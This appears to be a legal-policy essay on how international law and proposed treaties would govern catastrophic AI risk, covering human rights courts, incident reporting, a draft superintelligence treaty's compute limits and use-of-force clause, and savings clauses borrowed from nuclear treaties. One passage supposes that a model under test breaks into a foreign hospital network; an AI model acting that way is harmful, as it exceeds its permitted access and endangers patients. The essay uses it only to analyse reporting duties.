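*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recommends bringing cases to human rights courts, as climate campaigners have done, because these courts already have jurisdiction. The climate cases also show how the territorial reach of that jurisdiction limits this approach. On 9 April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the rights of a group of older Swiss women by doing too little about climate change. The same day, it rejected a claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other governments because the claimants were outside those governments' jurisdiction.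 By this reasoning, a French patient might be able to sue France for failing to regulate a dangerous French model, but a Kenyan patient harmed by the same model probably could not. Human rights law is more useful when a government uses AI on its own population. The legal scholar Mark Chinen, whom Lawfare interviewed, has raised concerns that opaque automated decisions conflict with Article 2 of the 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees a remedy.

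Two existing duties come closest to requiring that AI models be tested before release. One is the duty to review new weapons, which doesn't cover civilian models. The other comes from environmental law. In 2010, in a dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess an industrial project that risks significant harm across a border, but it left each state to decide what the assessment should contain. Even if a court extended this duty to AI, a government could claim to have complied by asking a developer for a two-page risk statement.

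Incident reporting has a similar gap. Suppose a company in country A discovers that a model it was testing has broken into a hospital network in country B. If A's government knows, B can argue that A must warn it, as Albania should have warned the British ships in the Corfu Channel. If only the company knows, international law does not oblige it to tell anyone. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states closed a comparable gap with a convention that requires a government to notify any state that a serious radioactive release might affect.

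In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, took a much smaller step in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They made a general commitment to share information. On reporting serious incidents across borders, they said only that they saw value in better arrangements and in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

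No general rule limits how large a model anyone may train, and customary law is unlikely to produce one soon. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its level of armaments, and it would probably treat computing power the same way. A state also doesn't have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres unless it has agreed to. The law of state responsibility applies only once a state has broken a rule, so without an agreed limit inspectors would have nothing to verify.

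Responsibility is hardest to establish when many people contribute to the harm. Suppose a company in state A releases a model, a hobbyist in state B removes its safeguards, and a gang in state C uses the altered model to shut down a port in state D. If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, D can hold each of them to account. But D must first show that A, B or C broke a duty, which is difficult because private actors released the model, altered it and carried out the attack.

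A treaty could remove that requirement. Under a 1972 convention on damage by space objects, a state must pay for harm on the ground from any satellite launched from its territory, even if nobody was negligent. States that launch a satellite together are each liable for the whole amount. Canada invoked the convention after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over its north in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. The Paris signatories recognised that legal frameworks should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", but did not settle who should pay.

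Supporters of a treaty can point to all these gaps without questioning the older rules. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues for a dedicated AI institution to fill a "governance gap", like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. "Governance gap" is accurate if it means that no international body supervises developers, but a government could still quote the phrase as evidence that existing law does not apply.

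### Which existing rules the proposals would touch

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he thought it was too late to call for a halt. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and possibly an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA. Türkiye's president also called for a common legal framework in his address.

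If Singapore's convention followed the model of the climate change convention, it would begin with principles and institutions and leave most details for later, so it would conflict with little existing law when states signed it. The risk would come from later decisions, because an agreement among the parties about what a treaty means can change how courts read it. Limits on autonomous systems would overlap with international humanitarian law (IHL) unless the convention excluded weapons. If the parties decided that an autonomous system is safe when a human can intervene, an army could cite that decision to justify using a drone whose operator has three seconds to check a target.

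Garekar describes the September call by 20 countries as a demand for binding international oversight, but the signatories only asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution. Inspections by such an institution would affect companies' trade secrets and states' control over their territory. A state can agree to inspections and change its own trade secret laws, so the proposal threatens older rules less than it might seem.

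*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal and includes a complete draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task could kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any AI training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Most proposals for an AI treaty rely on a computing threshold, usually lower than those in existing legislation, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

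Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. These limits raise few legal problems, since states may agree to restrict computing just as they restrict missiles, but the articles on research and on the use of force raise more.

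Article VIII of the draft would forbid members to assist prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it. The 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the exchange of ideas, and the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the freedom that scientific research needs. If the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, a government could defend the ban as necessary for national security, much as it defends secrecy about weapon designs. But the first covenant also requires any restriction to be provided by law, and that would be harder to satisfy. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could redraw the boundary of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days, so a student might break the rule by publishing something that had been legal the day before. One more sentence in the draft could require members to apply the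 ban consistently with both covenants, and so to give notice before punishing anyone.

Article XII goes much further, letting any member, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware to stop another state, member or not, from developing superintelligence. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". But Article 51 permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act when an attack is about to happen, but a training run is not an attack. Under IHL, a data centre that serves ordinary customers is not normally a military target.

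Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran as precedents. These cases show that states sometimes take such action, but they don't show that it is lawful. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

Members of the coalition could agree not to treat such strikes on one another as aggression, though lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent to force in advance. Article XII would not make a strike on a non-member lawful, because non-members would not have agreed to it and the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. It could still weaken the ban on force, because a treaty led by the United States and China would be strong evidence that governments now read Article 51 more broadly. Another government could then use that reading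 to justify a strike on a laboratory that studies viruses.

Article XII also requires members to minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". IHL forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the mission requires.

The drafters were more careful in Article X, which requires members to keep their satellite and signals monitoring consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". Using the same words in Article XII would leave the legality of a strike to the Charter and IHL. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, since Scher and colleagues made Article XII explicit so that no government would doubt the consequences of racing ahead. The draft already lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that should normally come before force. The Council can lawfully authorise military action, but any of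 its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) could veto it.

### Article 18 of the nuclear ban treaty

Drafters usually explain how a new treaty relates to older ones in an article near the end. In the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, this is Article 18, which became one of the most disputed provisions because almost all of the negotiating states already belonged to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT recognises five states as nuclear powers, forbids other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and obliges all members to pursue disarmament talks in good faith.

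An early draft of the ban provided that it "does not affect the rights and obligations" of its members under the NPT. Several delegations feared that the nuclear powers would claim a "right" under the NPT to possess nuclear weapons and argue that it overrode the ban, according to *Nuclear Ban Daily*, a newsletter on the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Egypt and others suggested deleting the article. Malaysia proposed copying the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which protects its members' obligations under "existing or future international agreements" if those obligations are consistent with it.

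The adopted Article 18 follows Malaysia's model but covers only existing agreements. As quoted in SIPRI's *The NPT and the TPNW*, the ban "shall not prejudice obligations" its members have under those agreements, "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty".

Critics replied that this condition subordinates the NPT to the ban. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the charge assumes a conflict between the two treaties. Such a conflict is hard to find, because an NPT member without nuclear weapons must not acquire them, must accept inspections and must pursue disarmament, and the ban is compatible with all three duties. Supporters go further in *How the TPNW Complements, Reinforces, and Builds On the NPT* (2023), calling the ban one of the "effective measures" towards disarmament that NPT members have agreed to negotiate. The blog post *Friend or Foe*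 (Arms Control Law, 2018) accepts that the ban goes well beyond the NPT, but argues that the real inconsistency is the nuclear powers' plans to modernise their arsenals.

Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that critics have also suggested Article 18 might let members of the ban give up existing obligations. The text doesn't support this, since it releases nobody from a duty that is consistent with the ban. The political worry is more reasonable, because a government that wanted to leave the NPT could point to its membership of the ban as proof that it still opposed nuclear weapons.

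Whether similar wording would protect existing law in an AI treaty depends on how strict that treaty is. Article 18 preserves older obligations only if they are consistent with the new treaty. This condition stops an older permission from weakening a complete ban, but in a looser treaty it could let the new text weaken an older duty. Suppose an AI treaty copied Article 18 and required companies to scan every private chat for signs of dangerous use. A court might find the older duty to protect privacy inconsistent with the scanning, and the clause would then not preserve that duty. Drafters who borrow from disarmament treaties should therefore leave out the condition if the AI treaty permits anything that older law forbids.

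### Other protective clauses and how they fail

Negotiators have several other ways to protect older rules.

| Tool | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Savings clause | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, 1998: nothing in its part on crimes limits "existing or developing rules of international law" for other purposes | Keeps older rules, and rules still forming |
| Minimum-standard clause | EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, 2000: no reading "restricting or adversely affecting human rights" that other law recognises | Lets stronger protection elsewhere continue |
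| Priority clause | North American Free Trade Agreement, 1992: listed environmental duties "shall prevail to the extent of the inconsistency" | Decides in advance which treaty wins |
| Ban on reservations | Rome Statute: "No reservations may be made to this Statute" | Holds every member to the same text |
| Narrow definition | Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995: weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness" | Leaves everything else to older rules |
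| Review clause | NPT: a conference every five years to check that its purposes "are being realised" | Lets members correct mistakes |

The Rome Statute's savings clause is wider than Article 2 of the CCW or Article 21 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty because it also protects rules that are still developing. But in *Furundžija* (1998), five months after states adopted the Statute, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acknowledged the clause and still used the Statute, with some caution, as evidence of customary law to help decide when helping a criminal is itself a crime. Neither this clause nor Article 21 can stop another court from treating the treaty that contains it as a sign of what governments believe.

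A minimum-standard clause can fail when members also want uniform rules. In 2013, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Spain could demand a retrial in Italy as a condition of surrendering Stefano Melloni, whom an Italian court had convicted in his absence. Spain's constitution protected him better than EU law did, and he relied on the EU Charter's minimum-standard clause. The court held that Spain had to surrender him without that condition, because a higher national standard must not undermine the primacy, unity and effectiveness of EU law. An AI treaty that sets common tests for models could lead to the same result. A country with a stricter test might be told that it was obstructing the shared system, even if the treaty allowed stronger protection.

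Minimum-standard clauses also assume that everyone can tell which rule protects people more. Reading all users' messages might prevent a biological attack but would certainly reduce their privacy. The clause would not help a judge decide which matters more.

Priority clauses are clearer, but they protect only what the drafters list. The North American trade agreement gave priority to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, but only once the convention was in force for all three members. The United States never ratified it, so the listing had no effect. Customary law is even harder to list, and a court might infer that negotiators meant any unlisted rule to rank lower.

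States can often get around a ban on reservations. The Rome Statute forbids them, but another article let a new member reject the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, and France and Colombia did so. Governments may also attach "understandings", as the United States and Britain did in 1977, and dispute whether these are reservations. A strict ban can also keep some states out of the treaty.

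Narrow definitions leave more to existing law but make it easier to claim that whatever they leave out is allowed. The protocol on blinding lasers doesn't cover blindness caused incidentally by lasers with another legitimate military use, so an army might overlook the general rule against unnecessary suffering, which still applies. A narrow definition of AI can also become obsolete. Scher and colleagues feared that a treaty covering only machine learning would encourage researchers to race ahead with a different method, so they defined AI broadly. They admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers.

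The NPT's review conferences decide by consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. A more effective review clause can be riskier, because it reopens agreed rules as well as outdated ones. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, amendments would take effect once the Executive Council agreed. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so those two could change a protection that the other members had accepted. Frequent review makes more sense for a technical limit, such as the computing threshold that two other campaigners, Miotti and Wasil, want states to reconsider at least once a year. Any change to people's rights should need every member's consent.

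A preamble is often the easiest place to mention older rules, but it protects them least. In 1966, the International Court of Justice held that the considerations in a preamble explain the moral and political basis of a treaty's rules but are not rules. Suppose an AI treaty's preamble reaffirms freedom of expression, while Article 7 obliges members to remove "harmful" AI-generated content within an hour. A judge could use the preamble to read "harmful" narrowly, but not to ignore the deadline. If the drafters put the reference to freedom of expression in Article 7, a government could delete a satirical video only if the video was harmful and deleting it respected freedom of expression.

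### Agreeing on current law first

Negotiators could agree on how current law applies to AI before writing new rules, which is the order that Kiribati and other small states urged in the cyber talks. Citing the agreed statement in the treaty would make it harder for governments to describe an old duty as new. This would take time, since the cyber talks took fifteen years to reach even a general statement that international law applies. The statement can also weaken the law itself if governments accept a softer version of a duty in order to reach consensus. Adopting the statement by vote would reduce that risk, but it would then be weaker evidence of what all states accept.

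Interpretive statements can come from outside government. Harold Koh, the former State Department legal adviser who defended the cluster munitions draft in 2011, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers. The group has published statements on how existing law protects health care, elections and infrastructure from cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatures from leaders in the field, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Koh said the group started because other efforts to develop norms "were all stalemated". The group also plans to address AI. Such statements can guide a judge, but they are not evidence of what states accept as law.

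A statement by governments would have more weight. In 2008, 17 states, including the United States and China, agreed on the Montreux Document about private military companies. Its first part restates the law that already binds states, and its second part lists good practices. This separation avoids the problem of the military AI declarations, which present binding duties and advice in the same voluntary form. The document is not binding, and its preface states that it "does not affect existing obligations". A similar text on AI could make existing duties harder to deny, but it could not oblige anyone to test a model or admit an inspector.

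### Help for small delegations

If an AI conference ran four working groups at once, a three-person delegation like Kiribati's could not follow them all, and might discover too late that one group had weakened a clause the delegation relied on. Organisers can limit parallel meetings and circulate changes to the text several days before a decision. In 2015, the General Assembly set up a voluntary fund to help developing countries attend the talks on marine life in the high seas.

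Each of these measures has a drawback. Holding fewer meetings in parallel makes the talks longer. Donors decide how much travel money to give, and that money does not pay for the specialists a government needs at home. Small states could pool their lawyers, as the Pacific islands do when one country speaks for the group, but each country then has less room to take its own position.

### Voting, and treaties without the main powers

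AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons ended without the binding rules that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had sought. Voting prevents a single government from blocking a text in this way, and it lets a majority keep a protective clause that a few states want to delete, as happened with the cybercrime treaty.

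But voting allows a narrow majority to adopt a text that many governments reject. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance over objections from the United States and the European Union. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Under a two-thirds rule, the draft would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast for or against. A resolution like this isn't binding, so the harm was small, but if a treaty were adopted by the same vote, the countries that matter most to it might never join.

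The nuclear ban shows how serious this problem can be. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, one voted against and one abstained, but no nuclear-armed state took part. The ban has been in force since 22 January 2021, as NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) records, but it does not oblige any nuclear-armed state to give up its weapons. *The Treaty on The Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2018) had warned that without these states the treaty might remain a statement of what the law ought to be, and might even reduce efforts to comply with the NPT. Even if such a ban became customary law, states that had consistently objected from the start could still claim not to be bound.

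An AI treaty without the United States and China would face the same problem, since most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Neither government signed the September call or the Paris declaration. American companies signed in Paris, but companies cannot join a treaty, and their voluntary promises are easier to withdraw than laws.

Countries other than the United States and China have some influence over AI that they lack over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the main processors. If the Netherlands and a few other suppliers joined a treaty that allowed exports only to countries with mandatory testing, they might persuade some governments that had refused the treaty to join it. Those governments would be under economic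 pressure but would have no legal duty to join, and the United States or China could retaliate. Taiwan, which is not a UN member, would need a special arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities.
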